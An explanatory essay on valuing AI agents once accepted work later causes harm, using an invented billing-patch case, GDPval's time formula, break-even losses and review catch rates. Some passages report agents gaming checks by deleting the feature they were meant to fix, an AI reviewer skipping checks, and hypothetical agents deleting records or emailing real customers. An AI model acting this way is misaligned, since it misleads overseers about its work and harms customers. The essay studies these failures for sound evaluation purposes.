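# Measuring the net value of AI agents when accepted work later causes harm

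## Why accepted work can be worth less than nothing

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things like edit files or run code. Companies use agents to write software, prepare documents and answer customers. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each result. The usual score counts accepted work, meaning outputs that pass the check, and does not include what happens after that.

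Some accepted work turns out to be wrong weeks or months later, and fixing it can cost more than the work was worth. An agent's net value is the benefit of its work minus the costs of running the agent, checking and redoing its work, and later harm, all compared with a baseline of what would have happened without the agent. Later harm is difficult to include because nobody knows about it when the work is accepted.

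### A patch to the billing code

In an invented but ordinary case, a firm that sells monthly subscriptions wants to charge customers who change plan mid-month for each plan by the day. A developer gives the job to an agent, which reads the billing code, writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and runs the firm's test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether parts of the code give the right results for known inputs. Every test passes. The agent then opens a pull request, which submits the patch for colleagues to review. One of them spends half an hour on it, finds the logic clear and merges it into the product.

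The patch charges customers twice for the day they switch plans, once under each plan. The old tests cover only customers who stay on one plan all month, and the tests the agent added contain the same miscount as the code. For three months, about 600 invoices a month go out a few dollars too high, until a customer's accountant adds up the days and finds the error.

Had this been a benchmark task, the result would be one success. The firm's own books look like this, with developers at $100 an hour and office staff at $40:

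| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six hours of developer time saved (the whole job by hand, review included) | +$600 |
| Running the agent | −$10 |
| Half an hour of review | −$50 |
| Position on the day of the merge | +$540 |
| Twenty developer hours to find and repair the fault | −$2,000 |
| One hundred office hours to correct 1,800 invoices and answer customers | −$4,000 |
| Balance | −$5,460 |

The refunds are missing from the table because the firm never had a right to that money. The customers did, and they went without it for up to three months. Nor does the table include anyone who cancels a subscription over the affair. Even so, ten more patches of the same kind, all of them sound, would not quite make up the loss. (All this supposes that a developer working by hand would have counted the days correctly. If the firm's developers make the same slip now and then, some of the loss was coming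 anyway.)

### How a run becomes a pass

A benchmark run starts with a task and a fresh copy of the files and applications the agent may use. The agent works until it stops or uses up its allowance, and then a program, a person or another model checks the result. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives two typical checks. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, runs tests on the project's code after the agent has changed it. AndroidWorld, which sets tasks on a phone, counts a message as sent only if it appears in the phone's message database. The main score is the share of runs that pass.

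Xu and colleagues also write the check as a formula, which shows how it can miss the billing loss. The assessment at time *t* is a function of the task, the workspace at the start, the actions up to *t*, and the workspace and outcome at *t*. The formula allows *t* to be late, and they allow for checks during a responsibility that stays open for months. In a typical benchmark, though, *t* is the moment the run ends, so the assessment misses all 1,800 wrong invoices, which come later.

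Tests have a second limit, unrelated to timing. In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller (2003) distinguishes a defect, which is a fault in the code, from a failure, which someone may eventually observe, and points out that a program without failures can still have defects. He repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal defects but never prove that there are none. The billing code had its defect from the first day, but the defect caused no failure until a customer changed plan, and nobody noticed the failure until someone counted.

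An agent can also pass a simple check by deleting the feature it was supposed to fix. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) studies this problem in coding agents that repair rule violations in pull requests. The researchers planted defects and built a scorer with three verdicts: "repaired", "feature removed", and "not repaired". A run counts as repaired only if every defect check passes and the non-test files that the pull request added still contain code. After reviewing scored runs, the researchers added rules for emptied files and reversed renamings. This moved nine runs, all of which a plain pass/fail score would have counted as successes, from "repaired" to "feature removed".

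Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) argue in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* that a pass establishes technical capability under stated conditions, and that productivity and economic value need to be measured inside the organisation. That seems right, but organisations mostly stop measuring too early as well. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. They found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmark. The teams they interviewed commonly measured the gain by comparing completion time with and without the agent. By that measure the billing patch is a clear success, since half an hour of a colleague's time replaced six hours of a developer's. Practitioners in the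 study did name delayed feedback as one reason agents are hard to evaluate.

### Who pays, and when

Acceptance is the decision to use an output, whether made by a test suite, an automated checker or a person. Accepting a wrong or harmful output is a false acceptance. An agent can also abstain by declining the task or passing it to a person. There are therefore five possible outcomes: accepting a good output, rejecting a good output, accepting a wrong or harmful output, rejecting a wrong or harmful output, and abstaining.

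| Outcome | Pass/fail score | Who pays | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and sound | Pass | The firm, for the run and the check; it gets the work in return | At once |
| Accepted and harmful | Pass | The firm, its customers and anyone who has built on the work | Run and check at once, the harm weeks or months later |
| Rejected though sound | Fail | The firm, for the run, the check and doing good work over again | At once |
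| Rejected and faulty | Fail | The firm, for the run, the check and doing the work properly | At once |
| Abstained | Fail | Whoever takes the task over | When the agent hands it back |

In the billing example, the merged patch scores a point even though it lost the firm far more money than rejecting it would have. If the colleague had spotted the double charge and rejected the patch, the firm would have lost $60 against the baseline, with $10 spent on the run and $50 on the review. A developer would then have spent six hours on the job, but the baseline already includes that time. The merged patch lost $5,460, which is 91 times as much.

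Wrongly rejecting a sound patch costs the same $60 in outlay, plus the $540 gain the firm could have had. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody goes back to study work they threw away. But it cannot exceed the cost of the run and the check plus the forgone saving, whereas the cost of wrongly accepting a faulty patch grows with every invoice until somebody notices.

Abstaining costs the firm even less if the agent does it early. An agent that stops after two minutes to ask which plan should cover the day of the change has cost almost nothing and raised the one question that mattered. A pass/fail score rates it the same as an agent that runs for an hour and produces unusable work. In practice, agents do differ in the resources they use when they fail. Salman and colleagues ran two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 closely measured tasks. When the researchers counted resources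 as well as results, NanoBot did better on 18 of the tasks. On ten of those 18, both systems had failed, and NanoBot ranked higher only because it used fewer resources.

The column for who pays matters because the person who accepts the work often isn't the one who bears the loss. Zeller cites a 2002 estimate that software bugs cost the United States nearly $60 billion a year, with end users bearing more than half. The figure is old and covers all software, not AI agents' work specifically. If the split is roughly typical, a firm that counts only its own losses will miss a large part of the harm. Evaluators have to decide at the start whose losses to count.

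### Silent harm and its neighbours

Silent harm is loss caused by accepted work that no check had flagged when it was accepted. Both conditions are necessary, but people often apply the term to problems that meet only one.

When an agent fails visibly, its work isn't accepted. The agent crashes, the tests fail, or the patch is so obviously wrong that the reviewer closes it within a minute. These failures can be frequent and infuriating, and they account for most low benchmark scores, but the loss stops when someone sees them. An agent that fails visibly on half its tasks may still be worth having if checking its work takes little effort, but that is much harder to argue for an agent whose failures look like successes.

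Reviewers sometimes knowingly accept low-quality work. A colleague may merge clumsy code because it is good enough and the deadline is tomorrow. Some developers in a trial by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that their finished work differed between tasks where they could use AI and tasks where they could not, for example in code quality or in how much documentation and testing they chose to add. Such differences belong in the net value calculation, as a lower benefit or as future upkeep, and the people who accept the work can estimate them at the time. If the clumsy code also hides a fault that nobody saw, only the fault counts as silent harm, because the reviewer knew about the clumsiness.

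A side effect outside the task is harm from something the agent did while working on the task. Suppose the agent emailed fifty trial invoices to real customers while testing the billing patch. The patch itself could be flawless, and even a careful review of the pull request would not reveal the emails, because they are not in it. Someone would have to read the log of the agent's actions. Side effects can stay hidden for as long as silent harm does, but finding them requires a different search. Evaluators who count the two together won't be able to tell whether better review would have helped.

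### The programmer who costs more than the work is worth

Software managers had a name for this kind of loss long before AI agents existed. G. Gordon Schulmeyer, who managed software engineering at the Westinghouse Electronic Systems Group (InformIT, *G. Gordon Schulmeyer*), wrote of the "net negative producing programmer". *Net-negative producers* (sleepyfox, 2012) quotes him, from a programmers' wiki, as saying that such people "insert enough spoilage to exceed the value of their production". He concluded that removing a poor performer often helps a team more than adding a good one.

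The line is widely repeated, but accounts of its source differ. sleepyfox's reference dates the article to 2001. Two entries in one online series of fact checks, both compiled without the full text, give earlier dates. *R0007/2026-03-19/C005* (2026) places the article in the magazine *American Programmer* in 1992, and *R0007/2026-03-20/C005* (2026) traces the concept to a handbook of 1987. Both entries give Schulmeyer's estimate that as many as three programmers in a team of ten may be net negative producers. The entry with the 1992 date adds that the share may reach half on projects with 30 to 60 defects per thousand lines of code. These figures are second-hand and are not a sound basis for estimates about agents.

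McConnell (1998), in *Dealing With Problem Programmers*, used two experiments to estimate that about 10% of programmers have negative productivity. In one, 13 of 166 programmers never finished the assignment. In the other, 6 of 60 professionals could not complete a debugging task that the experimenter considered simple. McConnell called such people "negative productivity programmers" because on a real project someone else would have to redo their work. At 10%, the chance that a team of seven has at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. But the experiments measured visible failures to finish, not the defects that McConnell says weak programmers leave in code their colleagues then build on, which are much closer to Schulmeyer's spoilage.

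The wider research on differences between programmers is also weak. Laurent Bossavit, whose criticism Communications of the ACM reports, argues that the studies behind the claimed tenfold gap are poor, that nobody has replicated their results, and that "productivity" has no clear measure in programming. Bill Nichols of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University also challenged the tenfold claim in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), attributing most of the differences in his data to a few very low performances. His finding is consistent with an emphasis on the bottom of the range, though a very low performance is not the same as a negative one.

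The logic still holds without the percentages. sleepyfox expressed it as a curve, *p* = *aˣ* − *b*, where *x* is a programmer's ability and *p* is their contribution to the project. Subtracting *b* turns the small positive contribution of programmers below a certain ability into a negative one, because others must spend their time on repairs. Even the poorest ditch digger makes some sort of hole, but Ford (2009) argued in *Developer Productivity* that software is different because today's code is the foundation for tomorrow's, and good developers have to go back and fix its flaws before they can move on.

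Such a programmer can look productive. *Net Negative Producing Programmer*, an entry in an online catalogue of bad project patterns, lists average or better nominal output, such as lines of code per month, among the symptoms. AkitaOnRails' *[Off-Topic] Net Negative Producing Programmer* (2009) describes the "cowboy" whom managers love for solving problems that he created himself. An agent can earn credit in the same way. If the firm gives the billing fault back to the agent that caused it, and this time the patch is right, a tally of merged pull requests will show two successes.

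## A formula for net value

To avoid crediting an agent twice for one bad patch, an evaluator has to put gains and losses in the same units and subtract the losses from the gains. In 2025, OpenAI researchers published a formula that does most of this for many kinds of professional work. It includes the time spent running the model, checking its output and redoing what fails, but has no term for bad work that passes the check. Adding that term is easy, and the result shows how large a loss the time saved can offset.

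### The time saved on GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, nursing and law. Experienced professionals drew the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished version of each. Experts from the same occupation then compared unlabeled versions from the model and the professional.

For the time analysis the researchers used 220 of the tasks. They supposed that an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole job by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time per task is then

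M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert spends on review, w is the share of drafts that are good enough, and H is the time to do the task by hand. The researchers took H from the professionals' own reports, which other experts checked. For R they used the time that graders needed when they first judged a task, and for w the share of drafts that graders rated better than the professional's version.

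For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in summer 2025, H was 404 minutes, R was 109, w was 0.39 and M was about 4.5:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert saves about 44 minutes per task and works 1.12 times as fast. Dividing 404 by 4.5 gives a much larger speedup of 90, and a similar figure appeared in the publicity. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that frontier models are roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but adds that these figures leave out human oversight, iteration and integration.

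Patwardhan and colleagues give both kinds of figure for four models:

| Model | Win rate (w) | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up, one try, then by hand | Speed-up, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The ranking by model time is the reverse of the ranking by time saved. The saving is H minus the expected time, or wH − M − R, which is positive only if w is above (M + R)/H, or about 28% for GPT-5's values. GPT-4o's w is well below that, and an expert who tries it first loses an hour per task. In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which helps only with models that already save time on the first try.

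The 44-minute saving would disappear if the redo term were only 18% larger. The published speed-up of 1.12 matches a calculation from averages, but Patwardhan and colleagues also found that win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. If most failures are on long tasks, the average redo takes longer than the average task, which makes the redo term larger. On the other hand, an expert can often fix a failed draft without starting again. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) varies the time needed to fix a failed draft from zero to a full redo, and finds that the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56.

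### Newer values for the same terms

The success rate has risen quickly since GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks, and OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in the first half of 2026. Both figures count ties as successes, while GPT-5's 39% counted only wins, so part of the rise comes from the change in definition. With w at 0.849 and everything else unchanged, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, so the expert saves about 230 minutes per task and works 2.3 times as fast.

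OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of the next release, gives no such figure. It reports Elo scores on a GDPval variant, which can't be used as w because they are relative ratings computed from pairwise comparisons.

Model time has grown because agents now work on a task for longer. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five models as agents on the same 220 tasks, and average times ranged from 8 to 51 minutes. On accounting workpapers, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports median runs of 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for auditors. The researchers warn that this comparison excludes senior review and corrective rework, as OpenAI's "100 times" figure also does. Longer runs probably matter less than they seem to, because the formula counts M as time the expert spends waiting, and most people would do something else in the meantime.

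Review now takes the most time, 109 of the 175 minutes at GPT-5.5's success rate, but it can be shortened. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases with an AI assistant were 24% to 34% faster than people without one, and more accurate. Cutting review time by that much would have raised GPT-5's saving on GDPval from 44 minutes to between 70 and 81.

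### The missing term

In the formula, the expert spends H minutes redoing every draft that isn't good enough. That is right only if the expert catches every such draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields do harm far out of proportion to their number.

Other experts rated the severity of GPT-5's failures, meaning drafts that had lost to the professional's version. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26% or so were bad, meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Since GPT-5 failed on 61% of tasks, it produced catastrophic drafts on about 1.8% of all tasks.

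In the remaining 23% of ratings, the second expert thought the model's draft was better. If those experts were right, w was 0.53 and the saving was about 100 minutes. But they reviewed only the drafts that had lost, and reviewing the winners too would presumably have turned some wins into losses.

Let q be the share of all tasks on which the expert accepts a bad draft, and D the average loss that follows from each, in minutes of expert time. These are the false acceptances. The expert doesn't redo them, so the share of tasks to redo falls from 1 − w to 1 − w − q, and the expected time becomes

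M + R + (1 − w − q)H + qD

A missed error therefore saves H minutes of redoing the work now and adds D minutes of harm later. A study that stops timing at acceptance counts only the H minutes saved. If experts accepted every catastrophic draft from GPT-5, the measured saving would rise from 44 minutes to 51. An expert who approved everything would finish in 114 minutes and record a speed-up of 3.56, the top of Lijo's range.

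Lijo produced this effect in a small experiment. He planted a wrong number in 30% of 40 short briefs of company figures and had an AI model check them. No wrong number got through when the prompt gave the true error rate, but when it put the rate at 3%, the model checked much less and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong number. Based on the minutes the prompt assigned to checks and errors, this saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused an average loss of 135 minutes.

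### The break-even loss

With GPT-5's values, the net saving per task is 44 − q(D − H) minutes. It reaches zero when

D = H + 44/q

This is the break-even loss, the average loss per false acceptance at which using the model gains nothing. GDPval does not measure how many catastrophic drafts get past a reviewer, so the slip rates below are assumptions. The dollar column repeats the calculation with the paper's cost figures: $361 for the task by hand, $86 for review and under a dollar for the model.

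| Catastrophic drafts that slip through (assumed) | q | Measured saving per task | Break-even loss in expert time | Break-even loss in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8% | 51 minutes | 47 hours | $3,300 |
| Half | 0.9% | 48 minutes | 87 hours | $6,300 |
| One in ten | 0.2% | 45 minutes | 408 hours | $29,900 |

Whether real losses stay below these levels depends on the work. One of the paper's examples of a catastrophic failure is insulting a customer, which might take a few hours of apologies to repair. A wrong diagnosis could cause a loss larger than any figure in the table. The billing fault in the invented example took 120 staff hours to fix, which is over the limit at the first two slip rates.

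The table also leaves out drafts that are merely bad. If one in ten of those is also accepted and takes 16 hours to sort out, the 44 minutes shrink by about 9, and the first break-even loss drops from 47 hours to 39.

An expert who keeps asking for drafts until one passes review saves more time, but also has more chances to accept a catastrophic one. If the expert accepts every catastrophic draft, the share of tasks that end badly rises from 1.8% to 4.5%. The time saved grows in the same proportion, so asking for more drafts leaves the break-even loss at 47 hours.

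A better model helps, at least on paper. With GPT-5.5's success rate, and if 3% of failures were still catastrophic, about one task in 220 would produce a catastrophic draft, and the break-even loss would be about 850 hours even if none were caught. But the 3% comes from GPT-5 and may not apply to GPT-5.5. A model that fails less often may fail in ways that are harder to spot, and its success rate would not show this.

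### Charging the agent, the reviewer or the system

A false acceptance requires a bad draft and a reviewer who misses the problem. If the agent makes a serious error on 1.8% of tasks and the reviewer misses half of those errors, q is 0.9%. There would have been no loss if either the agent or the reviewer had avoided their mistake, so by that test each is responsible for all of it. An evaluator who charges both in full counts every loss twice. Splitting the loss equally corrects the total, but the split is arbitrary.

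How losses are assigned should depend on what the evaluator is trying to decide. A firm deciding whether to use an agent at all should count each loss once, against the whole system: the agent, the tests, the reviewer and the permissions the firm gave them. To choose between two agents, the firm can put both through the same review and count against each agent the losses caused by its accepted work. To choose between two ways of reviewing, it can run both on the same drafts and count against each the losses caused by the errors it misses.

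An agent's record of harm at one firm may therefore not carry over to another with weaker review. Accuracy alone is also not a reliable guide to the cost of review. Xu and colleagues cite a study called READY, in which agents with similar accuracy when working alone needed different amounts of human assessment to meet the same standard of reliability. A fair comparison of agents counts the cost of the checking each one needs as well as the harm it causes.

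Sometimes neither is responsible. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer's prompt gave the time for a full check as 27 minutes, the time lost to an escaped error as 600 minutes, and the error rate as 3%. At that rate, skipping the check loses an average of 18 minutes, so it was sensible for the reviewer to skip it entirely in 29 of 40 cases. But the true error rate was 30%, which raises the expected loss to 180 minutes. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it opened a line that exposed one. A firm that blamed the reviewer and bought a better one would still have had the real problem, the wrong error rate in the prompt. The experiment tested one AI model that was given explicit time figures, so it doesn't show that people behave the same way, but the accounting would be the same if they did.

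### Errors that people would have made too

The formula so far has treated work done by hand as perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their analysis, along with leaving out the time people spend reviewing each other's work.

Lijo's version of the break-even loss accounts directly for human error. It divides the time saved per task by the extra defects per task, which is the defect rate with the tool minus the rate without it. Auditors measure both rates on finished work, without knowing how it was produced. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three defects per hundred tasks, it breaks even when each extra defect causes a loss of 600 minutes.

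He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even loss was about 47 minutes per extra wrong answer. Counting all 40 wrong answers per hundred against the tool would have lowered that figure to 29 minutes and made the tool look worse than it was. Still, few clients would put the loss from a wrong answer as low as 47 minutes.

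The same correction works on GDPval. If every catastrophic draft slips through, the expert accepts drafts on about 41% of tasks (w + q), and 4.5% of the accepted drafts are catastrophic. On the other 59% a person does the job either way, so human errors there cancel out. What matters is how often professionals would make equally serious mistakes on the tasks where the draft replaces them. If they do so 1% of the time, the break-even loss rises from 47 hours to 60. If they do so 4.5% of the time, the model adds no harm at all and the time saving is pure gain. (This takes every draft that won its comparison to be sound, which is generous to the model.)

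Counting the time spent reviewing human work also increases the time the model saves. If a supervisor spends as long reviewing a professional's version as the graders spent on a draft, the saving from GPT-5 rises from 44 minutes to 87.

The baseline must include people's own errors and the cost of checking for them. Only errors and checking costs above that baseline should count against the agent. If a reviewer would have missed the same error from a colleague, replacing the agent with a person would not prevent the loss, so the loss should be attributed to the review process.

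Changing the baseline can also greatly reduce an agent's measured value. Zeinali and colleagues credit an agent with the expert's time, priced at the median wage for the occupation, whenever an AI judge rates its output at least as good as the expert's. They then subtract the cost of the run. Against experts working without AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.2 produced a net value of about $72 per task. Against experts who used AI, the value fell by 70%, to about $22, because those experts took 23% less time and the agent matched their work only about half as often. For a firm whose staff already use AI every day, $22 is the relevant figure. Even that is too high if the agent does any harm. When an output is rated worse than the expert's, this scoring subtracts only the cost of the run, about $2 on average, no matter how much harm using the output would have caused. Zeinali and colleagues leave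 the costs of expert review and liability to future work.

### Harm that nobody discovers

Suppose the customer's accountant had never added up the days. The billing fault would still be in the code, and the firm's books would show a saving of $540, plus $1,800 a month in extra revenue from overcharging customers $3 on each of 600 invoices. An evaluator who looked only at the firm's accounts would conclude that the patch was better than a correct one.

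D has to include what the customers lost even if nobody discovers the harm, and the overpayments can't count as a benefit. But a defect that never causes a failure should enter the average as a loss of zero.

Nobody reports undiscovered harm, so auditors can count it only by looking for it. They can draw a random sample of accepted work, examine it more closely than the original reviewer did, and trace who was affected by each fault they find. They can then estimate q from the sample and D from the tracing. The baseline needs the same audit of work done by hand, because people's mistakes go undiscovered too. Comparing the agent's audited faults with only the reported human faults would make the agent look worse than it is.

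Audits also miss defects. Lijo points out that missing the same share in both groups makes the difference between them look smaller than it is, but can't create a difference where none exists. But an audit could mislead if it is better at catching the kinds of mistakes humans make, and agents may make unfamiliar ones.

When accepted work later causes harm, the formula should subtract the loss from the value of the whole system, including both the agent and the reviewer. Neither flagged the fault, and until an audit finds it, nobody can tell whether improving the agent or the review would have been cheaper.

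### Harm that another agent repairs cheaply

D still matters even if agents can fix faults for a few dollars. In the billing example, finding and repairing the fault cost $2,000 in developer time. An agent that did it for $10, plus $50 for half an hour of review, would reduce the total only from $6,000 to $4,060, because the firm would still have to spend $4,000 correcting 1,800 invoices and answering customers.

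Finding the fault sooner would save much more. After one week there would have been about 140 wrong invoices, which would have cost around $310 to correct. Making the code cheaper to fix leaves most of D unchanged, because most of D builds up before anyone notices the fault.

Repairs also go wrong. In *FinancialAuditBench*, ten models had to find and correct errors in completed workpapers. Every model raised the average score, but some workpapers ended up worse. A repair is therefore another piece of accepted work with its own q. If one repair in ten leaves a new fault as costly as the first, the expected loss rises by 11%.

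The baseline must also include the repair agent, because that agent could fix developers' mistakes just as cheaply. Including it lowers D on both sides of the comparison, so only the faults added by the agent being evaluated count against it. When a firm compares agents, it should charge the cost of a repair, including review, to the agent that made the fault. It should record the original task and the repair as one entry with one benefit when it assesses the system.

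### A rare loss that dominates the average

Suppose an agent saves 44 minutes on every task, but once in 10,000 tasks it causes a loss of 20,000 hours, roughly ten people's work for a year, perhaps by deleting records that the firm can't recover. That loss averages 120 minutes per task, so the agent's net value is minus 76 minutes per task. Yet a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no such loss, in which case it would show a saving of 44 minutes per task. If the loss did occur during the trial, the measured net loss per task would be far larger than 76 minutes.

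Using a bigger sample is rarely practical. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed to show with 95% confidence that an event is rarer than a given rate is about three divided by that rate, and the event must not occur in any of them. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means 30,000 cases. The AI drafter in Lijo's experiment made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, and he calculates that this puts its error rate below 2.1%. That limit is useful for ordinary errors, but it would not rule out a catastrophic failure rate like GPT-5's 1.8%.

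The benefits also vary between tasks, but an agent that does a task perfectly saves at most what the task would have cost by hand. Among GDPval's 220 tasks, the median value is $175, the mean is $398 and the maximum is about $4,100. The loss from doing a task badly depends on what the work is connected to, and an agent doing a cheap task can have access to something expensive.

An evaluator does better to report rare, severe losses separately from the average, with an assumed probability and size that readers can change. The baseline should include the disasters that people cause. Those are also rare, so the evidence has to come from years of incident records or insurance claims; a short trial with a human control group will show none in either group. Even a good estimate of the average may not settle whether to use the agent, since a firm that could not survive the loss has reason to refuse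 the risk however much the agent saves in an ordinary week.

The charge applies to the whole system because the firm decides how large a loss a single mistake can cause. If the firm had applied the billing patch to only 50 invoices in the first month and had someone check them by hand, the fault would have been just as likely, but the loss would have been a small fraction of $6,000. The firm could have set that limit without knowing q.

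## What review catches and what it costs

A false acceptance happens when a reviewer misses a bad output, but reviewers also reject some good work. The value of review therefore depends on both error rates and on its price.

### A thousand outputs

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. A reviewer catches 80 of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 good ones. The firm accepts 810 good outputs and 20 bad ones, so 2.4% of accepted work is bad.

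The firm then switches to a better agent that produces only 50 bad outputs per thousand. Its mistakes are subtler, and the same reviewer catches only 20 of them, or 40%. The reviewer still rejects one good output in ten. The firm now accepts 855 good outputs and 30 bad ones, so the bad share of accepted outputs rises to 3.4%.

We can take prices from the billing example. A sound patch saves $600. A faulty one also saves $600 but does $6,000 of harm, for a net loss of $5,400. Each run costs $10 and each review costs $50. As before, a rejected output earns nothing.

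| Per 1,000 outputs | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs produced | 100 | 50 |
| Bad outputs caught | 80 | 20 |
| Good outputs rejected | 90 | 95 |
| Outputs accepted | 830 | 885 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 20 | 30 |
| Bad share of accepted work | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Net value with review | $318,000 | $291,000 |
| Net value without review | −$10,000 | $290,000 |

Every measure the firm can see at the time of review has improved, with the pass rate up from 83% to 88.5% and rejections down by a third. But silent harm has risen by half, and the better agent is worth $27,000 less than the weaker one. A rising pass rate can mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that the reviewer notices fewer of them, and a firm can't tell which from the rate alone. To keep the number of bad acceptances at 20, the reviewer would have to catch 60% of the better agent's errors.

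In the last two rows, reviewing the first agent's work adds $328 of value per output, while reviewing the better agent's work adds $1. Catching 20 of the better agent's bad outputs still avoids $108,000 of losses, but wrongly rejecting 95 good ones forgoes $57,000, and the reviewer's time costs another $50,000. A firm in this position should probably look for a different kind of check before paying for more of the same review.

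These catch rates are invented, and a better agent's mistakes may not be subtler. But the same problem arises to some extent whenever a firm puts one check after another. If tests run first, the reviewer sees only the errors the tests missed, so a catch rate measured on raw output will overstate the share of those errors the reviewer catches.

### A check that costs less than a cent

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured both error rates for an automatic check. A harness is the software around a model that supplies things like plans, tools and checks. The study used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests such as returns and cancellations. A hidden scorer decides whether the outcome is right. Six models attempted 16 retail tasks, up to three times each.

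The check was crude. After the agent finished, the same model read at most the last eight messages of the conversation, each cut to 300 characters, and judged whether the job was complete. It could not look at the shop's database.

Of 229 runs with the check, 137 had invalid results. The check rejected 83 of those (61%) but also withheld 16 of the 92 correct results (17%). It let through 48 false passes (21% of all runs), compared with the 131 (57%) there would have been without it. In the other six invalid runs, the agent never claimed to have finished. Assuming that the agent presented every correct run as finished, the check lowered the share of bad results in accepted work from about 59% to 39%. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves roughly two bad results for every three good ones.

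To value an addition to the harness, Zhang and colleagues compare it with the plain agent:

net value = V × (rise in success rate) + L × (fall in false-pass rate) − added running cost

V is the value of a success and L the loss from a false pass. Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even loss:

L = (added running cost − V × rise in success rate) ÷ (fall in false-pass rate)

On tasks that change customers' records, the check lowered the false-pass rate by 48 percentage points and cost $0.0079 per run. The success rate was also 6.6 points higher with the check, but the check can't have caused this because it runs after the result is fixed. Based only on the drop in false passes, the check breaks even when a false pass costs 1.6 cents.

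This is too generous, because the success term still counts correct results that the check withheld. The check withheld correct results in 7% of retail runs and stopped false passes in 36%, so if a withheld result is worth nothing, the break-even loss becomes about 0.19V plus two cents. If a success is worth $20, the check pays for itself only when a false pass costs at least $3.88. At $2, the lower of the two losses that Zhang and colleagues consider, the check would lose money. In a small pilot with airline tasks, the check again rejected 61% of invalid results but withheld 7 of 17 correct ones, which raises the break-even loss to about 0.28V.

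By the time the check runs, the agent may already have cancelled the order or sent the refund, and rejecting the result doesn't reverse either. In that case, L should include only the part of the loss that early discovery prevents. In the billing example, early discovery would have prevented most of the loss.

Which improvement is worth more also depends on L. Zhang and colleagues tested a prewritten plan for each task, which mainly helps the agent succeed. When a false pass costs $2, the plan is worth $1.97 per run and the check $1.53. When it costs $200, the plan is worth $35 and the check $97. Someone choosing by success rate would pick the plan in both cases.

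### Choosing the cases that a person should see

Human review costs far more than a cent, so most firms need a rule for deciding what to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the READY study that Xu and colleagues cite, tested one such rule at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

Sixteen agent systems each carried out 750 audits of patient records. One audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard and answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also states how confident it is, as a percentage. The rule accepts the answer if that confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

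(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

Chatrath and colleagues split the cases into two halves of 375. On one half they looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while keeping estimated reliability five points above the target. They added this margin because a threshold chosen for doing well on one sample tends to do worse on the next. They then applied the threshold, unchanged, to the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen policies passed this test, compared with 46% without the margin.

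Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it on 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same system, the right answer had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and about 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half.

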